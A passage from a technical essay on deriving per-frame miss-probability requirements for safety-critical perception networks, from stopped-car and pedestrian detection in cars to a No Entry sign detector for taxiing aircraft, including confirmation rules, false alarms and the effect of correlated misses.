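| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two probabilities by how common the scenes are gives 10⁻⁴, or one dangerous pattern in 10,000 approaches. (The calculation assumes that misses in different frames are independent, which Salay and colleagues consider wrong for unusual-looking cars.) The crash probability is then a product of three terms:

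crash probability = probability of the situation × probability of the pattern in that situation × probability that the pattern causes a crash

The last term is 1 because they treat every such pattern as a crash. For the first term, they assume a junction every 500 metres, with a stopped car at each one. The product is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, which looks close to the usual hourly limits but is a probability per frame. At 40 km/h the car passes 80 junctions an hour, each with a crash probability of 10⁻⁴, so the hourly figure is 80 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.008, or about one crash every 125 hours.

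This is an upper bound, and most of it comes from a shortage of data. The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but they contribute almost 90% of the total because 67 frames leave so much uncertainty about the miss rate. The same calculation with the measured miss rates instead of the upper limits gives one crash in about 21,000 hours.

The usual measure of misses is *recall*, the share of all labelled objects that a detector finds. If a scene contains ten cars and the detector misses one, recall is 90%, whether the missed car is parked across the street or stopped directly ahead. The stopped-car calculation counts only misses of the car directly ahead, so a detector could miss the other nine, for a recall of 10%, without adding to this risk. Recall also averages over every situation in the test set, whereas Salay and colleagues need a separate rate for each hazard and each kind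 of scene. These separate rates are more relevant to safety but leave fewer frames to estimate each one.

### Pedestrian requirements and where their numbers come from

Published requirements for pedestrian detectors limit misses according to the pedestrian's distance and over consecutive frames. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets such requirements for a self-driving car in a British city. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) adapts them for SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. SMIRK's radar first finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, and a neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian.

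| | Gauerhof and colleagues | Borg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 30 | At least 10 |
| Limit by distance | Identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 m away | Miss at most 7% within 50 m; 93% accuracy within 80 m |
| Limit over consecutive frames | Miss no pedestrian in more than 1 frame in 5 | In 99% of five-frame sequences, miss no pedestrian within 80 m in more than 20% of frames |
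| Position error | At most 50 cm | At most 50 cm |
| False detections | Not covered | At most 0.1% per image within 80 m |

Neither set of numbers comes from an accident rate. Gauerhof and colleagues start from the requirement that the car "shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing", with no permitted failure rate. They chose 50 metres as the distance needed to stop comfortably from 60 km/h while slowing by 20 km/h every second. At that deceleration a car stops in about 25 metres, which leaves about 1.5 seconds to react. They allow one miss in five frames because the car's computer may not have time to find every object in every frame, and because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. They did not test this requirement because they had no access to the rest of the processing chain.

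Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in AMLAS, a guide to safety cases for machine learning from the University of York, and then checked in simulation that it suited SMIRK. Earlier research inspired the limits of 7% and 0.1%. In their hazard analysis, they rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but easy for the driver to control, and unnecessary braking as severe and almost impossible to control. No calculation connects these categories to the percentages.

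These requirements therefore don't determine what hourly limit a compliant detector would satisfy, because that depends on how often pedestrians step in front of the car and how many misses the braking system can tolerate. The one-in-five rule also has no stated time span. Applied over one second at 30 frames a second, it would allow six misses in a row.

SMIRK's rule for five-frame sequences is more precise, but it does not match the 7% limit on missed frames. The rule allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 7% of frames would miss two or more in 4.2% of sequences, and it would have to miss no more than about 3.3% of frames to comply. But a detector that missed exactly every fifth frame would pass the sequence rule with a miss rate of 20%.

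### How many errors are dangerous

Car makers can estimate how many of a detector's errors matter by calculating what each one would force the car to do. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues do this for three combinations of detector and tracker on two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. They group all the misses of one object into a single error and calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment to avoid the object. They count the error as critical if that braking reaches 4 m/s². When the detector reports an object that does not exist, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for it and count the error as critical if the total is 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) or more.

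Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the chosen thresholds. For missed cars and trucks alone, the share was between 68% and 81%, based on the counts in the paper.

Many of the remaining errors were probably harmless. Before calculating the braking, Kaul and colleagues check whether the two vehicles could collide within five seconds if each accelerated, braked or swerved within ordinary limits. This check ignores lanes and road boundaries. About 90% of the critical missed cars in nuScenes were outside the car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. When they used a stricter check that follows each vehicle along a single predicted path, the number of critical misses in nuScenes fell from 2,946 to 47. The stricter check can overlook collisions that a later manoeuvre would cause, so the true number may lie in between. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding errors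 worth examining, but not for certification.

Among the three systems, those with higher recall still had fewer critical misses, for both cars and trucks and in both datasets. An engineer who only wants to choose between detectors may therefore not need a criticality metric. But a failure-probability target depends on the number of dangerous misses, which here changed by a factor of 60 with the definition of "dangerous".

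### Errors that persist

A long miss is not always dangerous. Kaul and colleagues describe one recording in which the system missed a car in its own lane for about 16 seconds. Both vehicles were slowing to a stop, so avoiding the car would never have required braking at more than 2.4 m/s². In another recording, the system missed the car ahead for 38 frames, or 19 seconds, and the braking needed reached 10 m/s², the most its own vehicle could achieve.

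In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues tested the effect of duration directly by simulating a car that has to cross a one-way street through a gap between five other cars. In 8,695 runs, the car's controller received ordinary, slightly noisy information about the traffic. In another 9,661 runs, they added errors of six kinds, such as hiding a car, inventing one or delaying the information. Each error had a set probability between 1% and 50%. An *intermittent* error was drawn anew in every processing cycle, about 70 times a second. A *permanent* error was drawn once, at the start, and if it occurred, it lasted for the whole run.

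| Errors added | Odds of a collision compared with no added errors |
|---|---|
| Probability 1% | 0.64 (not significant) |
| Probability 5% | 1.00 (not significant) |
| Probability 10% | 2.36 |
| Probability 25% | 3.47 |
| Probability 50% | 8.53 |
| Intermittent, all probabilities | 2.34 |
| Permanent, all probabilities | 3.86 |

The comparison between intermittent and permanent errors is the most useful for setting a target. At a probability of 10%, an intermittent error affects about a tenth of the cycles in every run, while a permanent error affects every cycle in about a tenth of the runs. The average share of wrong information is the same, yet permanent errors raised the odds of a collision considerably more. Most runs in the permanent group contained no added error, because the average probability was 18%. By a rough calculation, the runs that did contain one ended in a collision about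 16 times as often as runs without added errors.

The effect of delays also depended on their duration. Information that arrived 0.29 seconds late had no significant effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision.

These results support counting long misses separately from isolated ones, but they don't justify ignoring isolated misses. The study had about 1,900 runs at each probability, and about one run in a hundred ended in a collision without added errors. The result for 5% is compatible with the odds of a collision rising by up to about half, and a study of this size could not detect the much smaller risks that matter for a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The study also covers only one junction and a simple controller that keeps recalculating when to cross.

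Even at this one junction, the effect of an error depended on which car it involved. Hiding or inventing the first car in the line raised the odds of a collision about sixfold. Doing the same with the third car cut the odds to about a quarter of normal, presumably because the controller took a different gap.

### When the planner changes

The main objection to relevance filters is that an engineer who counts only dangerous misses has to know how the rest of the vehicle will react to them, and other teams may change that at any time. In the stopped-car example, the dangerous pattern requires 14 misses, 9 because of the tracker and 5 because of the car's speed and brakes. Suppose a software update makes the tracker drop a car after five consecutive misses instead of nine, perhaps to reduce braking for objects that are no longer there. The dangerous pattern then requires only 10 misses. With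 the upper limit of 6.7% for ordinary scenes, its probability rises from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.3 × 10⁻³, nearly 300 times as high, even though the detector has not changed.

Salay and colleagues designed their method for changes to the detector, which developers retrain often. A new detector requires only new miss rates, while the hazards, patterns and formulas stay the same. But a new tracker, a higher top speed or a different braking policy changes the pattern, which means repeating the analysis that produced the 14. The one-in-five rule for pedestrians has the same weakness, since it relies on a later component that ignores changes lasting one frame.

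Counting every miss as a failure would avoid this dependence, but it would bring the target back to 2.8 × 10⁻¹² per frame. A very cautious filter would help little. The first check that Kaul and colleagues apply makes few assumptions about what the car will do, and 98% of misses would still count as failures after it. It is more practical to record the assumptions about tracking, speed and braking with the target, and to recalculate the target whenever one of them changes.

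The No Entry detector relies on fewer such assumptions because signs do not move, but its 12-frame window still depends on taxiing speed. If an airline let its aircraft taxi faster, the detector would have fewer frames to confirm each sign, and the limit of 0.1 per frame would no longer be valid.

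## Working back from an encounter to a single frame

The probability that the system fails to confirm a No Entry sign during an approach must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000. This is the detector's share of the limit on the alert. To turn it into a limit on p, engineers need to know how many frames an approach provides and how many of them the network can miss before the alert fails.

### Twelve frames in 1.2 seconds

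Pai lists the values behind the window of 12 frames. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react to an alert, the brakes slow the aircraft by at most 6 m/s every second, and the detector has to work from 85 metres away. The window follows from these values in three steps:

- while the pilot reacts, the aircraft covers 15.43 × 3 ≈ 46.3 metres
- while it brakes, it covers 15.43² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 19.8 metres
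- of the 85 metres, 85 − 46.3 − 19.8 = 18.9 metres remain for detecting the sign, and the aircraft covers them in 1.22 seconds

The number of frames in 1.22 seconds depends on the camera's frame rate. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel specify at least 10 frames a second for an earlier sign detector and give the network 100 milliseconds to process each frame, though they describe their numbers as arbitrary. Ten frames a second would provide the 12 frames.

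The two subtracted distances together make up most of the 85 metres, so a small change in either has a large effect on the remaining window.

| Change to one value | Frames available |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Detection from 100 m instead of 85 m | 21 |
| Reaction time of 2 s instead of 3 s | 22 |
| Reaction time of 4 s | 2 |
| Taxiing speed of 32 knots instead of 30 | 7 |
| Deceleration of 5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² | 9 |
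| Deceleration of 3 m/s² | 0 |

An aircraft might not reach the maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² on a wet taxiway. At 3 m/s² it would need 86 metres to react and stop, so it would pass the sign even if the network detected the sign immediately.

### Counting hits and misses

The network processes each image separately, and conventional software combines the results and handles everything else that depends on time. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss flight-control software company Daedalean, recommends this arrangement. The network is the hardest part to guarantee, and it is good practice to keep that part as small as possible.

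Pai's confirmation rule requires at least 6 detections in the 12 frames, in any order. An approach therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more frames. If k is the number of misses at which an approach fails, the encounter failure probability is the probability of k or more misses in n frames:

q = Σ C(n,i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i frames out of n. The formula is the upper tail of the *binomial distribution*, which describes the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. It assumes that every frame has the same miss probability and that misses in different frames are independent, although Pai acknowledges that consecutive video frames are not independent.

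With n = 12 and k = 7, the first term covers exactly seven misses. The network misses seven particular frames and detects the sign in the other five with probability p⁷ × (1 − p)⁵, and there are C(12,7) = 792 ways to choose the seven. At p = 0.1, the terms are:

- exactly 7 misses: 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵
- exactly 8 misses: 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁶
- 9 or more misses: about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷

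They add up to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, or one failed approach in 20,000, which is a quarter of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit. As p rises, q reaches that limit at about p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves a margin.

The result holds only for a window of 12 frames. If the aircraft could brake at only 5 m/s², the window would have nine frames, and an approach would fail after four misses. At p = 0.1, q would then be 8.3 × 10⁻³, more than 40 times the limit. If the speed instead rose by two knots to 32, the window would have seven frames and two misses would be enough. The alert would then fail in about one approach in seven (q = 0.15), compared with one in 20,000 for the 12-frame window.

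### The seventh power

When p is small, the first term dominates and (1 − p) is close to 1, so the formula reduces to

q ≈ C(n,k) · pᵏ

which here is 792p⁷. At p = 0.01 the approximation is about 5% too high. At p = 0.1 it gives 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. It never gives a result that is too low, because it counts an approach with eight misses several times, once for each set of seven frames among the eight. An engineer can therefore use it for a quick and cautious estimate. Solving 792p⁷ = 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives p ≈ 0.114, slightly stricter than the exact 0.124.

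The seventh power makes q very sensitive to p. Under the approximation, doubling p multiplies q by 2⁷ = 128. The exact factor is smaller at high miss probabilities, but still large.

| Per-frame miss probability p | Encounter failure probability q | Compared with the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 400 times lower |
| 0.10 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 times lower |
| 0.124 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | At the limit |
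| 0.15 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 times higher |
| 0.20 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 20 times higher |
| 0.30 | 3.9 × 10⁻² | 190 times higher |

Doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 raises q about 78-fold. If the network missed 20% of frames instead of 10%, the alert would fail once in about 260 approaches instead of once in 20,000.

Conversely, a large change in the limit has little effect on the permitted p. If assessors reclassified a missing alert as a major failure and made the limit a hundred times stricter, the permitted p would fall only by half, from 0.124 to about 0.06. If they made it a million times stricter, as for a catastrophic failure, p could still be 0.016. A network that missed one frame in 60 would then be good enough for a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Few regulators would accept this, and they would be right to be suspicious, because the result depends entirely on the assumption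 that the seven misses in one approach are statistically independent.

### Other confirmation rules

Engineers choose the number of detections that the rule requires, and each choice results in a different limit on p.

| Detections required in 12 frames | Misses that cause a failure | Highest p that meets the limit | q at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.492 | 10⁻¹² |
| 4 | 9 | 0.230 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
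| 5 | 8 | 0.173 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 7 | 0.124 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 6 | 0.083 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 9 | 4 | 0.026 | 2.6 × 10⁻² |
| 12 | 1 | 0.000017 | 0.72 |

Pai considers rules that require five, six or seven detections and reads from a graph that p ranges from 0.087 to 0.177. The formula gives 0.083 to 0.173. This small difference matters because, with seven detections required, a network with p = 0.087 would exceed the limit by about a quarter.

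The original safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and allowed p as high as 0.19. According to Pai, they used the Poisson distribution with little justification, while acknowledging that the binomial would be more precise. The *Poisson distribution* describes how many rare events occur in a given period when only their average number is known. It sets no upper limit on the number of events, so it assigns some probability to 13 misses in 12 frames. It is close to the binomial when each event is very unlikely, but a miss probability of 0.19 is too high for that.

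Pai's criticism is fair, but the choice of distribution does not explain why the earlier limit of 0.19 is more lenient. The Poisson distribution, applied directly to the number of misses in a window, overstates the chance of eight or more and would limit p to about 0.128, compared with 0.173 for the binomial. The earlier limit may come from a different safety objective. With p = 0.19 and five detections required, the binomial formula gives q = 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is the detector's budget per flight before halving and twice the limit that Pai applies.

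A rule can also require the detections to be consecutive, so that a single miss in the middle of a run restarts the count. If six consecutive detections are required, two misses, for example in the sixth and twelfth frames, can be enough to prevent confirmation. At p = 0.1, q is then 0.15, which is 3,000 times as high as when the six detections may come in any order. To meet the limit, the network could miss only 0.3% of frames.

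Requiring only three consecutive detections is less strict, since it takes at least four misses to break up every run of three. But q is still 1.5 × 10⁻³ at p = 0.1, and the limit on p is 0.060. That is half the limit under Pai's rule, even though Pai's rule requires twice as many detections.

### From 0.1 to a requirement on recall

Nobody can observe p directly, because it is an average over every frame the aircraft might encounter. Developers can only measure how often the network misses the sign in a set of test images. Pai therefore sets a separate requirement for each quantity. The true miss probability, p, must not exceed 0.124, the value at which q reaches the limit, and the miss rate measured in testing must not exceed 0.1. The gap of 0.024 allows for a difference between the two, and the test set needs enough images to keep the difference within that gap.

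A network that misses at most 10% of the signs in its test images has a recall of at least 90%, so the requirement can use a measure that developers already report. Unlike the percentages in the pedestrian requirements, the 90% comes from a safety objective.

However, the test images have to match the frames in the calculation. All 12 frames come from the stretch between 85 and 66 metres from the sign, where the sign is small in the image. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) includes a simulated detector whose probability of detecting an obstacle depends on the car's distance from it, and real detectors usually behave similarly. Suppose the network misses 18% of signs in this stretch and 2% of those closer than 66 metres. In a test set with equal numbers of both, its recall would be 90% and it would pass. But each of the 12 frames would have a miss probability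 of 0.18, and q would be 2.1 × 10⁻³, ten times the limit.

Variation within the 12 frames is less of a problem. As an extreme case, suppose the network misses 20% of signs in the first six frames and none in the last six. The average is still 10%, but seven misses are impossible, so q is zero. If misses are independent and the average miss probability over the window is 10%, q is highest when p is the same in every frame.

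### What a lenient rule costs in false alarms

The requirements derived so far cover only misses, so they do not rule out a network that reports a sign in every image. Such a network would have a recall of 100%, but the alert would sound all the time. The calculation also assumes that no other object in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. To include false detections, Pai suggests a multinomial model, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes per frame.

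Radar engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. A radar sends out a series of pulses and reports a target if at least M of N pulses return an echo above a threshold. A low M finds more targets but also turns more noise into false targets. Frey (1996) derived an approximation for the best M, meaning the one that works with the weakest signal for given values of N, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. His method begins with limits on both kinds of error, whereas Pai's rule of six follows from a limit on misses alone. (Frey's approximation would not apply directly to the sign detector. It covers detection probabilities up to 0.95, and the sign detector needs 0.9998.)

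The effect on the sign detector can be illustrated with an invented *per-frame false-alarm probability*, f, the share of sign-free frames in which the network reports a sign. Suppose that the software checks the latest 12 frames after each new one, and that false detections are independent. A new false alert begins when the number of false detections among the latest 12 rises from five to six. For this to happen, the newest frame must contain a false detection, the frame that has just left the window must not, and exactly five of the 11 frames in between must contain one. The probability for each new frame is

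C(11,5) · f⁶ · (1 − f)⁷ = 462 · f⁶ · (1 − f)⁷

At f = 0.05, this is 5.0 × 10⁻⁶. The detector has far more opportunities for a false alert than for a missed alert, because an approach to a sign provides one window of 12 frames, while ten minutes of taxiing provide 6,000 frames. The expected number of false alerts is 6,000 × 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.03 per taxi operation, or one in about 33 operations. This is 150 times the detector's whole budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for both kinds of error. At f = 0.01, false alerts would use about 1% of the budget.

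If missing and false alerts each receive half of the budget, the two requirements can be calculated for each confirmation rule.

| Detections required in 12 frames | Highest per-frame miss probability | Highest per-frame false-alarm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.212 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.157 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.111 | 0.019 |
| 7 | 0.074 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 0.044 | 0.053 |

With Pai's rule, the network may miss 11% of signs but must keep false alarms below 2% of the frames without a sign. The requirement of 0.1 for misses is therefore still strict enough after the budget is halved. Changing the rule from six detections to four would nearly double the permitted miss probability but cut the permitted false-alarm probability to a sixth. A lenient rule suits a network that tends to miss signs, and a strict rule suits one that tends to raise false alarms.

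Requiring three consecutive detections is also a poor choice for this window. At f = 0.02, it would produce about 300 times as many false alerts as requiring six detections in any order, and it would tolerate fewer misses. Requiring six consecutive detections would produce about 1/400 as many false alerts as Pai's rule, but the network could miss no more than 0.3% of signs if it were to meet the limit on misses.

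No confirmation rule can filter out an object that the network mistakes for a sign in every frame, such as a red notice on a fence. The notice would produce 12 false detections in 12 frames, which satisfies even the strictest rule in the earlier table. Developers have to find such objects in testing and correct the errors through training.

An equal split of the budget also assumes that the two failures are equally serious. Cima and colleagues studied a different system, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft. If it keeps running below 300 feet, where it should be off, vehicles and aircraft on the ground can trigger false alerts during take-off and landing. They classify this as a major failure because it adds to the crew's workload in a critical phase of flight, but they classify a complete loss of the system as minor if the crew knows about it. A false No Entry alert is probably less disruptive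 at taxiing speed, but one that made a pilot brake hard in front of another aircraft would be a reason to set a separate limit for false alerts.

### The tolerable miss ratio

Pai adds one more requirement, a *tolerable miss ratio* of 0.187. It limits the share of the frames in a detection window that the network may miss. The calculation takes the average number of misses in 12 frames at p = 0.1, adds one standard deviation (a measure of how far the number typically lies from its average), and divides by the number of frames:

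(12 × 0.1 + √(12 × 0.1 × 0.9)) ÷ 12 = (1.2 + 1.04) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.187

The safety objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ affects this number only through the choice of p, and Pai gives no reason for adding one standard deviation instead of two or three. The ratio is too strict as a limit for every window. It allows 2.24 misses in 12 frames, which in practice means two, while the confirmation rule allows six. A network with p = 0.1 misses three or more frames in 11% of windows, so it would violate this requirement on about one approach in nine even if it satisfied all the others.

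The ratio would be too lenient as a limit on the long-run average. A network that missed 18.7% of all frames would comply, but q would be 2.6 × 10⁻³, 13 times its limit. The requirement of p ≤ 0.1 would then be stricter and make the ratio redundant.

The ratio would be more useful as a warning sign than as a requirement. Three or more misses should occur in about 11% of windows at p = 0.1 and in 44% at p = 0.2. An engineer who counted such windows could notice after a few dozen approaches that p had doubled. Alert failures would be too rare to show this as quickly, since even at p = 0.2 the alert would fail only once in about 260.

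## When consecutive frames fail together

The encounter failure probability of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the No Entry detector assumes that misses in the 12 frames of an approach are independent. If they are not, the alert can fail far more often than the permitted once in 5,000 approaches, even if the network misses only the 10% of frames that its requirement allows.

### Twelve views of the same sign

At 30 knots, the aircraft moves about 1.5 metres between frames. The sign looks about 2% larger in each frame than in the one before, and about 25% larger in the twelfth frame than in the first. The light, the weather and any dirt on the lens stay the same. The network does not use its earlier outputs, and similar images usually produce similar outputs, so if low sun hides the sign in the first frame, it probably hides it in the twelfth.

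At the invented airport A, the network missed every sign that had low sun behind it or was partly hidden, and p was 0.1. If conditions stay the same throughout each approach, one approach in ten produces twelve misses, and q is also 0.1.

However, similar images do not always get the same response. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) describes cases where a detector's score for an object drops in a single frame but is high in the frames just before and after. A confirmation rule handles these isolated misses well. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) mention both persistent and momentary errors in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. Difficult conditions cause the persistent errors, while small discontinuities in the network cause errors that vanish in the next frame.

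Their measurements show that errors persist across many frames. Their network estimates how a runway lies in the camera image, and they calculated the *integrated autocorrelation time* of its errors, which is roughly how far apart in time two errors must be to count as unrelated. Averaged over the approaches in the training data, it was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the quantity estimated, or 16 to 21 frames at the system's 6 frames a second. These are measurement errors rather than missed detections, so a sign detector may behave differently.

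Misses can also come in long runs. The three dangerous episodes in *MTBF Model for AVs* comprised 17 of 25,200 frames. If 17 misses had fallen at random among those frames, the chance of any two being adjacent would have been about 1%. The paper nevertheless models the number of perception errors with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that errors occur independently.

### The sign detector with correlated misses

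The *beta-binomial model* is a simple way to include this dependence. It gives each approach its own miss probability, which applies to all 12 frames and is higher for harder approaches. Across approaches, these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with an average of p. Given an approach's miss probability, its frames are independent. But that probability isn't known in advance, so each miss is evidence that the approach is hard and that further misses are more likely.

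The spread between easy and hard approaches depends on ρ, the correlation between any two frames of the same approach. At ρ = 0 all approaches are equally hard and the model reduces to the binomial. At ρ = 1 the network misses either all the frames of an approach or none. The curve has two parameters:

α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

and the encounter failure probability is

q = Σ C(n,i) · B(α + i, β + n − i) / B(α, β), summed from i = k to i = n

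where B is the beta function, which most statistical software provides. For p = 0.1 and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, α is 0.9 and β is 8.1.

The calculation is also possible by hand. After i misses and j hits in an approach, the probability that the next frame is a miss is (α + i)/(α + β + i + j). The first miss therefore has a probability of 0.9/9 = 0.1, a second straight after it 1.9/10 = 0.19, a third 2.9/11 = 0.26 and a seventh 6.9/15 = 0.46. Multiplied together, the seven probabilities give 1.19 × 10⁻⁴, about 1,200 times the 10⁻⁷ for independent frames. Five hits must follow, with a combined probability of 8.1/16 × 9.1/17 × 10.1/18 × 11.1/19 × 12.1/20 = 0.0537. The order makes no difference, so the result applies to each of the 792 ways to place seven misses in 12 frames:

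- exactly 7 misses: 792 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.0537 ≈ 5.06 × 10⁻³
- exactly 8 misses: 2.07 × 10⁻³
- 9 or more misses: 1.01 × 10⁻³

The sum is 8.1 × 10⁻³, or about one failed approach in 120. That is about 40 times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 160 times the result for independent frames.

| Correlation ρ | Probability of a miss, given a miss in another frame of the approach | q at p = 0.1 | Compared with the limit |
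|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 times lower |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | Just below |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 11 times higher |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 times higher |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 4.4 × 10⁻² | 220 times higher |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 500 times higher |

A correlation of only about 0.011 eliminates the margin between 0.1 and 0.124. At ρ = 0.1, the network would meet the limit only if it missed at most 0.9% of frames.

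The average number of misses per approach is 1.2 in every row of the table, so the problem does not show up in recall. Correlation even raises the share of approaches with no misses, from 28% when frames are independent to 44% at ρ = 0.1.

Changes that would easily reduce q if frames failed independently also help much less when failures are correlated. Suppose that a faster camera doubles the number of frames to 24, and the rule requires 12 detections. The binomial formula then predicts that q falls to about 9 × 10⁻⁸. With ρ = 0.1, however, no number of frames would bring q below about 3 × 10⁻³ under a rule that requires detections in half of them, because the miss probability exceeds one half on about that share of approaches. Requiring fewer detections lowers q but increases false alerts. At p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the system meets the limit only if two detections in 12 frames are enough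 to confirm a sign. If the network then reported a sign in 1% of sign-free frames, independently of one another, the crew would get about six false alerts in ten minutes of taxiing.

### Misses that come in runs

The beta-binomial model treats all frames of an approach alike, so a miss in the first frame affects the twelfth as much as the second. If a shadow or a reflection lasts only a few frames, a *two-state Markov chain* is more realistic. Each frame is either a hit or a miss, and its probabilities depend only on the frame before. The chain needs p and one persistence parameter, s, the probability that a miss follows a miss. To keep the long-run share of misses at p, a miss must follow a hit with probability

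p(1 − s)/(1 − p)

and a run of misses lasts 1/(1 − s) frames on average. There is no short formula for q, but a program can calculate it frame by frame. It keeps a probability for each possible number of misses so far, separately for sequences that end in a hit and in a miss, and after 12 frames adds up the cases with at least seven misses.

| Probability s that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses (frames) | q at p = 0.1 |
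|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5.7 × 10⁻² |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.1 × 10⁻² |

An average run of two frames, a fifth of a second, is enough to exceed the limit more than fiftyfold.

The choice of model also affects q. The Markov chain with s = 0.2 gives a q 18 times lower than the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.1, even though neighbouring frames depend on each other about as strongly in both. The effect of a miss fades after a few frames in the Markov chain but lasts for the whole approach in the beta-binomial model. To tell which value of q applies, developers therefore need the correlation between frames half a second or a second apart, as well as between neighbouring frames.

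Some hazards depend directly on the length of a run. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) takes up the stopped-car scenario, in which 14 consecutive misses lead to a crash. For N frames and a dangerous run of L misses, the Markov chain gives an expected number of dangerous runs of

p · s^(L−1) · [1 + (N − L)(1 − s)]

With N = 55, L = 14 and the upper limit of 6.7% for the miss rate in ordinary scenes, independent frames would produce such a run about once in 700 trillion approaches. With s = 0.8, the run would occur about once in 30 approaches. Salay and colleagues allow for this dependence in their safety case, where the linking expression, their formula connecting single-frame errors to the dangerous pattern, may differ from one condition to another.

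### Pai's defence of independence

Pai concedes that dependent frames violate the binomial model's conditions, but keeps the model for two reasons. First, it is used only to specify the requirements, which developers must then verify on real, dependent image sequences. Second, a fixed network is at best right on every image and at worst wrong on every image, and random behaviour lies in between. Pai concludes that requirements based on random behaviour are "the tolerable worst-case", and that a system verified against them will also meet the safety objective.

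The argument from extremes fails because misses that cluster by approach also lie between the extremes, yet are worse than random behaviour. The network at airport A has a recall of 90% and satisfies the per-frame limit, but the alert fails on one approach in ten. Pai's requirements exclude this network because they also limit q itself to 2 × 10⁻⁴. A compliant system is therefore safe enough, but the per-frame requirements do nothing to ensure this.

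Nor is complete dependence the worst case for a given p. A network that missed exactly seven frames in 17% of approaches and none in the rest would also have p = 0.1, and the alert would fail in 17% of approaches. It cannot get any worse than that. The average number of misses per approach is np, and each failed approach accounts for at least k of them, so

q ≤ np/k

whatever the dependence between frames. To guarantee q ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁴ from the per-frame figure alone, p would have to be at most 7 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 12 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, or one miss in about 8,600 frames.

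| What engineers assume about the frames of an approach | Highest p that meets the limit |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.124 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 0.009 |
| All hits or all misses | 0.0002 |
| Nothing | 0.00012 |

A network can also exceed the per-frame limit without being unsafe. If it missed exactly every third frame, p would be 0.33, but no approach would contain more than four misses and every sign would be confirmed.

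Pai's first reason is sound, so the safety claim has to rest on the encounter requirement, which allows seven or more misses in at most one approach in 5,000. Developers can check this directly, without assuming anything about how misses depend on each other, but each recorded approach counts as one result instead of twelve. The limit of 0.1 per frame is still convenient during development, when teams compare many networks on single images. But a team that trains to 0.1 without measuring the correlation may learn only in the final tests that it needed a limit closer to 0.01.

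### Counting effective independent frames

Engineers sometimes summarise dependence as an *effective number of independent frames*. If any two of n frames have correlation ρ, an average over them is as precise as an average over

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent frames. With n = 12 and ρ = 0.1, this is 12/2.1 = 5.7. For errors that fade with time, the effective number is roughly the length of the recording divided by the autocorrelation time. If the sign detector's misses persisted as long as the runway network's errors, about three seconds, the 1.2-second window would amount to a single look at the sign, and q would be close to 0.1.

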